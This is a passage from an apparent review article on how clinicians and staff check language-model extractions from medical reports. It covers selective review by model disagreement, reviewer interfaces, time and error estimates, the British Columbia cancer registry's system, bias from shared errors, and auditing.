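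A queue full of false alarms could have the same effect as high trust. At Duke, with the stronger primary model, a reviewer would confirm two or three correct labels for each error. After a morning of this, a reviewer may start confirming labels without opening the report. None of the studies above measured how reviewers' accuracy changes with flag precision. A team can monitor accuracy by adding a few known errors to the queue and comparing how many of them reviewers correct at the start and end of a session. If reviewers are less accurate when more flags are false alarms, removing flags caused by wording alone would help them catch real errors as well as save them time.

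### People who expect errors find more of them

In *Beyond Majority Vote*, Cecil and Freedman (2026) studied how people label factual errors in 541 chatbot answers to medical questions. Medical professionals, students and AI researchers served as the first annotators, marking errors in each answer section by section. GPT-5 then searched the same answers for errors. The team sent 834 suspect sections, mostly those on which annotators disagreed with each other or with GPT-5, to adjudicators, some of them medical experts and others fact-checkers.

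A single first-pass annotator found only about 20% of the errors in the final labels. When two medical experts adjudicated the same section, both saw an error 79% of the time and neither did 2% of the time.

Selection explains much of this contrast, because the adjudicators received only suspect sections. But the experts' verdicts also did little to separate bad sections from good ones. On the sections that two experts judged, they answered "error" about 89% of the time. Two people who gave that answer at random 89% of the time would agree on about 80% of sections (0.89² + 0.11²). The experts agreed on 81%. Perhaps nearly all the sections were wrong, or perhaps the experts reported errors because they expected them. To find out which, the team would have had to give the experts some sections that nobody suspected.

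GPT-5's apparent accuracy also depended on whose labels it was judged against. Only 2% of the errors it reported counted as real when checked against sections on which all the first-pass annotators agreed, compared with 90% when checked against labels that included the adjudicators' verdicts. Cecil and Freedman saw a similar pattern in another dataset, MedExpert, where medical experts confirmed 78% of the errors that GPT-5 found in sections the dataset's annotators had left unmarked.

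Chatbot answers are harder to judge than extracted values, because the adjudicator needs medical knowledge or outside sources, while a reviewer can usually check an extraction against the report. Still, a clinician working through a review queue is like the adjudicator in that every item is suspect, and may change correct values. A clinician reading an unflagged record may overlook most of the errors, as the first-pass annotator did. Mixing some values the models agreed on into the queue, without marking them, would show how often reviewers change values without good reason and could reveal some errors the models share.

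### People and models fail on different fields

*Who Fails Where?* (Li, Deslandes and colleagues, 2026) compared a research assistant with three locally run models on 49 ultrasound reports about endometriosis, a disease in which tissue similar to the lining of the womb grows elsewhere. Each report had 185 fields, and an expert sonographer supplied the reference standard. The research assistant was right on 98.4% of fields (about 3 errors per report), and the best model, gpt-oss-20b, was right on 86.0% (about 26 errors per report).

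| Type of field | Number of fields | Best model's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Date | 2 | 97.3% |
| Number | 6 | 92.7% |
| Free text | 19 | 80.0% |
| Category | 157 | 77.3% |

These figures conflict with the overall score of 86%. Most of the fields are categorical, so the accuracies in the table imply an average of about 78%. The ranking of the field types may still be correct.

The model's errors on categories and free text included omissions, misread negations and terms assigned to the wrong category. The research assistant rarely misunderstood a report. The typical human mistake was to read a nodule's three dimensions correctly but not enter each in its own field. Li and colleagues therefore propose having software check whatever a rule can verify and people review the fields that need interpretation.

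A rule can also catch the research assistant's mistake, for instance by requiring the three dimension fields to be either all filled or all empty. Reviewers can introduce formatting errors, so a team should run such checks again after the reviewer saves a correction.

Dividing the work by field type alone would save little time here, because categories and free text make up about 96% of the fields. A team would need disagreement or another signal to choose which of these to check. Telling the model in the prompt which seven fields mattered most raised its average accuracy only from 87.0% to 88.8%.

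The averages also hide a few reports on which the model's accuracy fell below 65%. Some had an unusual layout, and others contained many negated or conditional findings. A reviewer used to occasional errors may not expect a report in which a third of the values are wrong, so a person should check the whole of any such report.

#### Fields that users trust

In *EndoExtract*, the same group (Li, Deslandes and colleagues, 2026) built a review tool after watching two research assistants at work. Both assistants trusted extracted numbers but doubted anything that called for interpretation. The tool therefore requires a person to check only five interpretive fields, such as the type of endometriosis and whether there are nodules on particular ligaments. It extracts more than 150 other fields without mandatory review.

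*EndoExtract* describes the fields that skip mandatory review as quantitative, but only eight of the 185 fields in the comparison study were dates or numbers. If the two lists of fields are similar, most of those that skip review are categories, the type on which the model did worst. Users may trust fields that the model gets wrong, so a team should measure accuracy before exempting a field from review.

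An interface that highlights a few fields may also make the rest look approved. Four specialists who discussed this tool in a workshop identified false reassurance as one of the main risks. Visual cues and automatic checks could encourage users to skim and miss errors. The tool has no way to limit this risk yet.

### What reviewers need to see

Reviewers' clearest request is for a quick way to reach the source. *"I Know Where to Look," But Does the LLM?* (Sivaraman, Turnham and colleagues, 2026) describes eight months of building and testing Libretto, a chart abstraction tool, with seven cancer research teams. Clicking on an extracted value opens the note it came from, which one researcher said "makes it easy to verify".

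EndoExtract highlights the supporting sentences in the original PDF. Research assistants can now open a report with one click instead of four or five steps through a secure connection and shared folders. Showing the whole document also keeps each sentence in context. A phrase such as "acute rejection suspected" under "Clinical details" would mean something different under "Conclusion".

One Libretto user found two conflicting extractions in a single pathology report, one from the diagnostics section and one from the clinical history. The user wanted the one from diagnostics but could not tell the model to read only that section, because reports vary in structure. Another user took dates of diagnosis only from pathology or surgery, because clinicians' notes were not always accurate. Others considered a note's date or whether it came from their own hospital.

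To settle a conflict between sources, a reviewer needs to see the type, date and section of each source and the project's rule for choosing between them. Without a written rule, two reviewers may resolve the same flag differently, and each could cite a highlighted sentence in support.

Reviewers need different support for blank fields, because there is no passage to jump to. Participants in the EndoExtract workshop preferred a blank to an unsupported value, and asked for the tool to mark blanks so that users do not have to look for them. Reviewers also have to search the record to confirm that a fact is missing. Libretto offers a text search across patients and notes, which users requested.

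Both studies show what users want, but neither measured whether these features make reviewers more accurate. Sivaraman and colleagues did not run a blinded accuracy test, and they invited the researchers who used Libretto to become co-authors. One user checked results five patients at a time and revised the prompt until the results looked right. That is a sensible way to improve a prompt, but the final batch cannot give a fair estimate of the prompt's accuracy because the user stopped revising when that batch looked right.

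### One answer, two answers or a blind reading first?

A review screen can show the primary model's answer alone, show both models' answers, or hide both until the reviewer has recorded a value.

Showing the reviewer a single answer is quickest, and most of the studies of AI drafts tested a similar setup. Showing only one answer is also the most likely to cause automation bias, because the reviewer sees no alternative.

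Showing both models' answers can help the reviewer see why they differ. For example, if one model reports 18 glomeruli and the other 11, the reviewer should know to look for a second core. But the reviewer may also assume that one of the two answers is right. At Great Ormond Street, both models were wrong on about 37% of the values on which they differed, although some of those were only differences in wording. A screen that shows two answers therefore needs an equally prominent space for a third. The hospital's team did not test whether its side-by-side screen led to better corrections.

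A blind reading avoids anchoring on the first judgement but takes longer, because the reviewer has to find the answer unaided. In *The AI-Enabled Scientific Frontier* (2026), which is not a clinical study, people extracted comparisons from research papers before GPT-4 checked them, an order chosen to avoid automation bias. A person then settled the disagreements. The team did not try the reverse order, so the number of errors this order prevented is unknown.

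Cecil and Freedman's medical experts also judged each section before seeing anyone else's opinion. They then read the comments from annotators and GPT-5 and could revise their verdicts. Some who had seen no error, or had wanted more information, changed their answer to "error". Cecil and Freedman warn that a persuasive comment can mislead an expert even at this stage. A team that records the first answers can later check how often reviewers changed their minds and whether their new answers were better.

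*Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* describes a meta-analysis by Liu and colleagues of 52 studies of clinicians working with AI. Clinicians who considered the AI's output alongside their own assessment did better than those in a sequential hand-off. This is the closest evidence to a comparison between showing answers early and blind reading, and it may favour showing answers early. But a hand-off passes work from one party to the other, whereas in a blind reading the same person makes both judgements.

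None of these studies compares all three screens on the same extracted values. A hospital could do so by randomly assigning a few hundred labelled fields, some with incorrect extracted values, to the three screens. It would then count the errors left in place, the errors replaced by other errors, the correct values changed and the minutes spent. Until someone does this, a blind reading makes most sense for important fields that take seconds to read, such as transplant status.

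### Who should review what?

Some flagged extractions don't need a clinician's review. The table shows a way to divide the work that fits the evidence, though none of these studies has tested it as a whole.

| What raised the flag | Who should review it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Unreadable output, a missing note or a whole report that failed | Data scientist | One repair may clear many flags |
| A count, date or measurement stated in the text | Registrar or research assistant | The task is careful reading and correct data entry |
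| A suspected diagnosis, an unusual case or a doctor's reason for a treatment | Clinician | The answer depends on clinical judgement |
| Two notes that conflict | Clinician first, then registrar | The clinician writes a rule and the registrar applies it |

Technical faults can fill a large part of a review queue, as in the pulmonary embolism study, and clinicians can do little about them. But data scientists also need clinicians' help. The Libretto teams spent hours deciding which notes to give the model, because the clinicians knew which notes were useful and the technical staff knew how the database stored them. Most of the clinicians could not understand or edit the database queries that selected the notes.

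The research assistant's 98.4% in the ultrasound study suggests that trained staff without a medical degree can resolve most flags about explicitly stated facts. Vague wording is harder to resolve because clinicians use phrases such as "possible" and "suspicious for" differently. One EndoExtract participant thought that a model given fixed definitions might apply them more consistently than people, but wanted an experienced person to judge atypical cases.

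Seniority does not guarantee the right answer. In the multiple sclerosis study, the senior neurologist sided with the pre-medical student in many disagreements. A second reviewer who has not seen the first one's decision may be worth the extra time for the few fields where an error could affect a patient's care.

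## How much work does selective review save, and how many errors does it leave?

After selective review, a database still contains the errors that nobody flagged and the flagged errors that the reviewer failed to correct. One formula covers both:

errors left = initial errors × (1 − catch rate × share of flagged errors corrected)

Suppose a primary model fills in 10,000 fields and gets 1,000 of them wrong. A second model disagrees with it on 2,000 fields, which include 550 of the errors, so the catch rate is 55%. If clinicians correct 85% of the errors they see, they fix about 470 and leave about 530. The error rate falls from 10% to 5.3%.

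The table compares this queue with other ways of reviewing the same 10,000 fields. Two rows use the flagging and catch rates from the neuroimaging study of four models. Every row assumes that clinicians correct 85% of the errors they see, and error counts are rounded to the nearest ten.

| What clinicians check | Fields checked | Errors never seen | Errors seen but not corrected | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
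| Nothing | 0 | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |
| A random 20% | 2,000 | 800 | 30 | 830 |
| Fields on which two models differ | 2,000 | 450 | 80 | 530 |
| Fields on which fewer than three of four models agree | 2,100 | 600 | 60 | 660 |
| Fields on which any of four models differs | 4,200 | 190 | 120 | 310 |
| Everything | 10,000 | 0 | 150 | 150 |

With four models, the stricter rule doubles the number of checks but cuts the remaining errors from 660 to 310, so a team with enough time has good reason to choose it. Additional checks eventually find fewer errors. In the two-model example, clinicians correct about 23 errors per 100 checks in the queue but would correct fewer than 5 per 100 in the other 8,000 fields.

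The number of errors left depends as much on how well reviewers catch them as on which extractions are flagged. Clinicians in the discharge-summary trial caught only 27% of wrongly expanded abbreviations. At that rate, reviewing the two-model queue would leave about 850 errors, more than carefully checking a random 20% of extractions would leave.

The formula doesn't include errors that reviewers introduce by changing correct values. The two-model queue contains 1,450 correct values, so if reviewers wrongly changed 2% of them, they would add 29 errors. In a full review, the same rate would add 180 errors, raising the number of errors left from 150 to 330. If reviewers wrongly changed more than about 5% of correct values, checking everything would leave more errors than checking only the queue.

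### The British Columbia Cancer Registry

A Canadian cancer registry uses selective review in its routine work. *ELM* (Gondara, Simkin and colleagues, 2025) describes how the registry assigns pathology reports to 19 tumour groups, such as breast, lung and lymphoma. The group determines which specialist registrar codes the rest of the report.

About 90,000 reports a year must be assigned to a group. The registry's older software matched words against rules, so it could mistake a skin cancer on the breast for breast cancer. It assigned no group to about 40% of the reports and made so many mistakes on the others that registrars checked all 90,000.

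The new system starts with six small classifiers. The team took three existing models and fine-tuned two versions of each, training them further on the registry's own reports. One version reads the beginning of a report, where the diagnosis usually is, and the other reads the end, where pathologists often add comments. If at least five of the six classifiers choose the same group, the system normally accepts that group.

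The exceptions are cervix, multiple myeloma, skin and "primary unknown" (a cancer that has spread from an unidentified place), which the registry's experts knew to be difficult. Reports in these groups, and reports on which fewer than five classifiers agree, go to a language model, Mistral Nemo. It classifies about 15% to 20% of all reports, choosing from a short list of typically two to four likely groups and giving a reason. Registrars then review the reports flagged for the language model, those in the difficult groups and a random 5% sample.

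The team tested the system on 2,058 reports from 2023 and 2024, which registrars had labelled individually. The six classifiers had an F1 score of 0.91, and adding the language model raised it to 0.94. The language model alone, choosing from all 19 groups, scored 0.88. Sending every report in the difficult groups to the language model raised the F1 score for skin from 0.58 to 0.74 and for cervix from 0.90 to 0.98, although the test set contained only 19 skin and 26 cervix reports.

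The combined system chose the wrong group for 123 reports (6%). Of these, 31% concerned cancer that had spread. For example, the system classed a liver biopsy as gastrointestinal, although the report said the cancer probably came from the colon or rectum, which have their own group. Rare tumours accounted for another 23% of the errors, and patients with more than one cancer for 19%.

At the same error rate, about 5,400 of the 90,000 reports a year would have the wrong group before registrars reviewed any. The paper does not report how many of the 123 errors would have gone to a registrar, so its results can't be used to work out what share of errors review would catch or how many would remain.

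#### Hours saved and audit results

Checking all 90,000 reports by hand would take an estimated 750 to 900 hours a year, with the lower figure assuming 30 seconds per report. The system cut manual review by 60% to 70%, according to the paper, which would save about 450 to 630 hours. The paper's abstract instead gives the saving as 900 hours, which is the upper estimate for checking every report.

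The number of reports that registrars review may have fallen by more than the 60% to 70% saving in time. The language model's share, the random sample and the difficult groups (about 4% of the test set) add up to less than 30% of reports. The flagged reports probably take longer than average to check, which could explain the difference.

According to Gondara and colleagues, quarterly audits have found no more errors than fully manual work produced. They do not give the number of reports checked or errors found, so the claim is hard to assess. The registry probably has the data to support it. A random 5% of 90,000 reports is 4,500 a year, enough to estimate the error rate each quarter to within about one and a half percentage points.

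### How long does a check take?

Estimates of time saved often rest on assumptions about how long a check takes. In *How Often Do Large Language Models Agree with Each Other*, the neuroimaging team estimated that selective review would save about 59% of the work. Under its plan, reviewers would skip the 910 items on which all four models agreed, quickly check the 330 on which three agreed, and fully review the other 754. The team assumed that a quick check takes 0.2 times as long as a full review:

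work left = (330 × 0.2 + 754) ÷ 1,994 = 41%

| Cost of a quick check, compared with a full review | Work saved |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 59% |
| 0.5 | 54% |
| 1 | 46% |

The time assumed for a quick check makes little difference because only 17% of the items get one. The assumption that every item takes equally long to review in full could matter more. More than half of the unanimous items came from simple fields and only 21 from complex ones, so the skipped items were probably the quickest to review. If the other items take twice as long, the saving falls to 47%, or to 40% if a quick check also takes half as long as a full review.

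#### Measured times

Lee and colleagues timed their two reviewers, who answered 12 questions about each thyroid cancer report. One averaged 2.0 minutes per report and the other 1.4, or about 10 and 7 seconds per answer. At that pace, checking all 10,000 fields in the example would take 19 to 28 hours, and checking only the 2,000 flagged fields would take 4 to 6 hours.

The estimate of 4 to 6 hours applies only if a reviewer can check one field without reading the rest of the report. If each report has 12 fields and 20% of all fields are flagged at random, 93% of reports will contain at least one flag. A reviewer who has to read each of those reports in full will save almost no time. Real flags tend to cluster, so fewer reports contain one, but in the pulmonary embolism study at Duke, flags on 3% of labels still appeared in 26% of reports. Linking each flagged field to its supporting passage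 may therefore save as much time as flagging fewer fields.

Gondara, Arbour and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging AI Innovation and Healthcare Needs*, use invented figures to show how a tool could save review time. The tool reduces the number of reports to review from 1,400 to 1,100 and highlights the important sentences, which cuts the reading time per report from a minute to 30 seconds. Total reading time falls from 1,400 minutes to 550. The shorter queue accounts for 300 of the 850 minutes saved, and faster reading for the other 550.

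*Cutting chart-review time and improving database accuracy in inflammatory bowel disease* (Neuse, Janssen and colleagues, 2026) measured how long it takes to check a model's answers. Three doctors and a medical student each extracted data on ten patients by hand and checked a model's extractions for ten others. Patients' charts typically contained more than 250 notes. Extracting by hand took a median of 9.4 minutes per patient, and checking took 3.6 minutes, or 0.38 times as long. Using this ratio in the neuroimaging calculation gives a saving of 56%.

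The time saved varied by field. Finding the date of diagnosis took 1.08 minutes by hand and 0.22 minutes with the model. The model made no clear difference to the time needed for smoking history or type of bowel disease. A model seems to save the most time when the reviewer would otherwise have to search through many notes, and little when the answer is easy to find.

The participants were also more accurate with the model's help (89% compared with 68%), though only one clinician had produced the reference standard. They may have saved some of the time by not searching the notes for values that the model had missed, which the interface did not show.

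Two other studies, however, found no statistically significant time savings from using a model. In *Efficacy of a Large Language Model Data Extraction System in Evidence Reviews*, a randomized crossover trial, people took an average of 27.5 minutes to extract data from papers with a model's help and 34.5 minutes without it. In *Verifiable Summarization of Electronic Health Records Using Large Language Models*, eight physicians took 9.45 minutes to answer a questionnaire about patients' heart failure with a model's summary and 10.30 minutes without one.

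The largest reported saving comes from *Large Language Model Versus Manual Review for Clinical Data Curation*, a study of breast cancer records. Physicians spent about 46 minutes per case by hand (1,025 hours for 1,336 cases) and about 3 minutes per case with a model (96 hours for 1,734 cases). The two groups contained different patients, and the physicians reviewed them about three years apart, so the model may not explain the whole difference.

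### Some errors do more harm than others

The formula for errors left counts a wrong transplant status and a wrong minor count equally. A team can instead give errors different weights. The next table applies the weights chosen by Vijayaraghavan and colleagues to the errors in seven fields that a comparison of Gemma with Llama would miss. It assumes that a clinician corrects every flagged error.

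| Field | Errors left | Weight | Weighted errors left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transplant | 90 | 3 | 270 |
| Other abnormality of glomeruli | 50 | 3 | 150 |
| Medulla present | 48 | 2 | 96 |
| Cortex present | 12 | 2 | 24 |
| Glomeruli scarred throughout | 0 to 20 | 3 | 0 to 60 |
| Glomeruli scarred in part | 0 to 42 | 1 | 0 to 42 |
| Total glomeruli | 0 to 9 | 3 | 0 to 27 |

Transplant status accounts for 40% to 50% of the weighted total. The two models agreed on it in 369 of the 400 reports, and 90 of those answers were wrong. Checking all 369 would take about an hour at the thyroid reviewers' pace, and about one check in four would find an error. A clinician should check every report for this field.

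Weights of 1 to 3 can set priorities, but they don't measure harm, which depends on how people use the data. A researcher estimating how many children at a hospital have had a transplant may tolerate a few wrong values, but a doctor choosing a child's treatment cannot rely on a low average error rate, because that child's value may be wrong. Vijayaraghavan and colleagues restrict their workflow to research because the model that compared free-text answers was unreliable.

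The type of error also matters, because a cancer registry can remove a false alarm later but may never find a cancer that its software screened out. The British Columbia registry therefore set a 2% limit on missed reports for one of its systems.

In *Adapting Natural Language Processing Models Across Jurisdictions*, Simkin, Rizvi and colleagues (2026) used two models to identify cancer reports in Newfoundland and Labrador, and counted a report as cancer if either model did. One model alone missed 48 cancer reports and the other missed 54, but both missed only 24 of the same reports. The rule also produced more false alarms, very roughly 60 more than one model and 170 more than the other, calculated from the paper's rounded figures. When missing a case is much worse than raising a false alarm, a system can settle disagreements this way and leave people to remove the false alarms.

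### How the remaining errors can bias a study

A low error rate can still distort a study if the errors affect one group of patients more than another. Suppose researchers compare rejection rates between 1,000 transplant patients on drug A and 1,000 on drug B, and 200 patients in each group had a rejection. Most patients on drug A attend a hospital that records rejection on the second page of its reports, and the program often passes only the first page to the models. Both models therefore miss 60 of the 200 rejections among patients on drug A and none among those on drug B.

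| | Drug A | Drug B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| True rejections | 200 (20%) | 200 (20%) |
| Recorded rejections | 140 (14%) | 200 (20%) |

Of the 2,000 values, 60 (3%) are wrong, but drug A now appears to reduce rejection by 30%. The models agree on all 60 errors, so none are flagged for review. If these errors were divided equally between the groups, both would have a recorded rejection rate of 17%, and the comparison would correctly show no difference. Selective review removes errors on which the models disagree, so those that remain are more likely to have a shared cause, such as a missing page, that affects some patients more than others.

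*Benchmark Illusion* (Yang and Wang, 2026) simulated a similar problem with 10,000 patients, some of whom received a new antibiotic. An AI annotator checked each patient's notes for a side effect such as a rash. In the simulation, the drug multiplied the odds of the side effect by about 2.7.

| Annotator's errors | Accuracy | Estimated effect on the odds |
|---|---|---|
| Random, on 15% of patients | 85.0% | × 1.9 |
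| Misses 25% of side effects in treated patients and 1% in others | 93.6% | × 1.4 |
| Misses 3% of side effects in treated patients and 30% in others | 93.8% | × 4.2 |

The two more accurate annotators gave the worse estimates on the study's log-odds scale. One made the drug look much safer than it was, and the other much more dangerous.

Yang and Wang found a milder version of this in real data from a trial of a reading programme in American schools. When eight language models rescored the pupils' essays, the estimated benefit ranged from 0.19 to 0.35, compared with 0.44 from human scores. The model whose scores correlated best with the human ones did not give the closest estimate.

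Standard accuracy scores cannot rule out this kind of bias. Sondhi (2026), in *Bias-corrected Cox regression with AI-extracted covariates via calibration summary statistics*, shows that two extraction systems with the same F1 score can introduce different amounts of bias into a survival analysis, such as one estimating how much each extra millimetre of tumour raises the risk of death.

Sondhi proposes a correction that uses a labelled sample. In the simplest case, with one extracted variable, the analyst measures how much the true value rises, on average, when the extracted value rises by one unit, then divides the original estimate by that slope. For example, if tumours recorded as 10 mm larger are actually 8 mm larger on average, the slope is 0.8. An estimated effect of 0.08 per millimetre then becomes 0.08 ÷ 0.8 = 0.10.

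With several variables, the analyst needs a table of slopes, because an error in one variable can affect the estimates for others. Sondhi recommends that companies selling extracted data publish this table with their accuracy scores. The method works best for measurements and only approximately for yes/no fields. It also assumes that extraction errors are unrelated to the patient's outcome once the true value is known. If a model misreads tumour size more often in patients who later died, for instance because their notes are longer, the correction can fail.

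### Auditing the accepted values

If a random audit of 300 accepted values finds no errors, the rule of three puts the error rate among accepted values below about 1%, with 95% confidence. If 1% of the values were wrong, the chance of finding no errors would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. The upper limit on the error rate is higher if the audit finds errors.

| Errors found in 300 checks | Estimated error rate | Upper limit with 95% confidence |
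|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 1.0% |
| 1 | 0.3% | 1.6% |
| 3 | 1.0% | 2.6% |
| 5 | 1.7% | 3.5% |

In the example of 10,000 fields, 450 of the 8,000 accepted values are wrong, so checking 300 of them would turn up about 17 errors. To rule out error rates above 0.5%, a team would need 600 checks without an error, and to rule out rates above 0.1%, it would need 3,000. These figures assume that the auditor notices every error. If the auditor notices only 85% of them, 300 checks without an error can rule out only rates above about 1.2%, instead of 1%.

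The sample size needed for an audit barely depends on the size of the dataset, so an audit takes up a larger share of the work in a small project. Checking 300 values adds little to a registry's work, but in the neuroimaging study, with 1,994 items, it would reduce the estimated saving from 59% to about 44%. The running error estimate from the line-of-therapy study requires no extra work, but it cannot replace an audit because it uses a formula to predict errors in unreviewed cases.

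#### Fields and patient groups

An audit of 300 values spread over nine fields can miss a field with a higher error rate than the others, because it checks only about 33 values per field. Finding no errors in 33 checks shows only that the field's error rate is probably below 9%. A sample that small can still reveal a serious problem. For example, 33 random checks of the transplant answers on which Gemma and Llama agreed would find about eight errors. Auditing 300 values for each of the nine fields would take 5 to 8 hours at the thyroid reviewers' pace.

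Auditors should also sample separately from each group that a study compares. In the two-drug example, checking 100 patients per drug who were recorded as having no rejection would find about seven errors for drug A and none for drug B, enough to prompt a search for the cause. Gondara and colleagues recommend comparing a model's training data with the population by age, sex and ethnicity. It is sensible to group audit samples by the same characteristics and by the hospital that wrote the report.

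#### A blinded audit in British Columbia

The British Columbia registry has published the details of an audit of another of its systems, which decides whether a pathology report describes a tumour that the registry must record. Gondara, Simkin and Devji (2024), in *A Clinical Trial Design Approach to Auditing Language Models in Healthcare Setting*, designed the audit like a clinical trial. Experts classified a random sample of reports without knowing what the model had decided. The aim was to show that the model's accuracy was within two percentage points of the experts', which the team assumed to be 98%. The required sample was:

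number of reports = 2 × ((1.96 + 1.96) ÷ 0.02)² × 0.98 × 0.02 = 1,506

The first 1.96 sets the usual 5% significance level, and the second gives the audit a 97.5% chance of confirming that an equally accurate model is equivalent.

Experts had one minute per report, so the audit takes about 25 hours. The registry divides it into monthly batches of about 126 reports, each taking about two hours. One batch is too small to detect a slight decline in accuracy but can reveal a large one. If accuracy fell from 98% to 85%, a batch would contain about 19 errors instead of two or three.

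The first audit found a decline of that size. The model correctly identified 98% of reportable tumours in its test set but only 85% in routine use, and its accuracy on non-reportable tumours fell from 90% to 70%. The team had deliberately included many unusual non-reportable tumours in the training data, and the test set came from the same selection, so it did not reveal the problem. The model also used fixed cut-offs that no longer worked on ordinary reports.

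The team replaced it with two simpler models trained on a random selection of reports, and the new system passed its audit. The audit sampled only reports that the older rule-based software had already classed as reportable, so it could not find tumours that the software had wrongly excluded. For the same reason, a hospital that searches for relevant passages before running its models should audit some of the records in which the search found nothing.

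### Testing again after a change

An audit describes the system and records as they were when the auditors drew the sample. Gondara and colleagues recommend auditing a running model regularly, for example every six months, because clinical practice, reporting standards and the mix of patients change. A team should also test again whenever it changes the model, prompt, extraction rules or the program that compares the answers. If an outside company hosts the model, the hospital needs to know when the company updates it.

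Keeping a fixed set of labelled reports makes these tests easy to repeat. After each change, the team can rerun the system on the set and compare each field's accuracy, share flagged and catch rate with the previous results. The catch rate can fall even when accuracy rises, so checking accuracy alone is not enough. The neuroimaging team likewise advises recalculating its thresholds after any change to the models or the extraction method.

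A fixed set cannot reveal problems with a new report template, because all its reports use the old one. Suppose a laboratory moves the referring doctor's suspicions to the end of its reports, where the conclusion used to be. Both models might start copying "acute rejection suspected" as the diagnosis, while their scores on the old reports stayed the same. The share of fields flagged might not change either, since the models would agree. To find this error, the team has to label a sample of reports in the new template.

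Moving a system to another hospital or region is a larger change of the same kind. Before using the British Columbia models in Newfoundland and Labrador, Simkin and colleagues trained them further on local reports from 2022 and 2023. The models performed similarly on 18,549 reports from 2024 and on reports from 2022 and 2023 that had been held back from training. A hospital that adopts another's system can test it on a smaller scale by having clinicians check every value at first, and accepting answers the models agree on only after auditing its own records.
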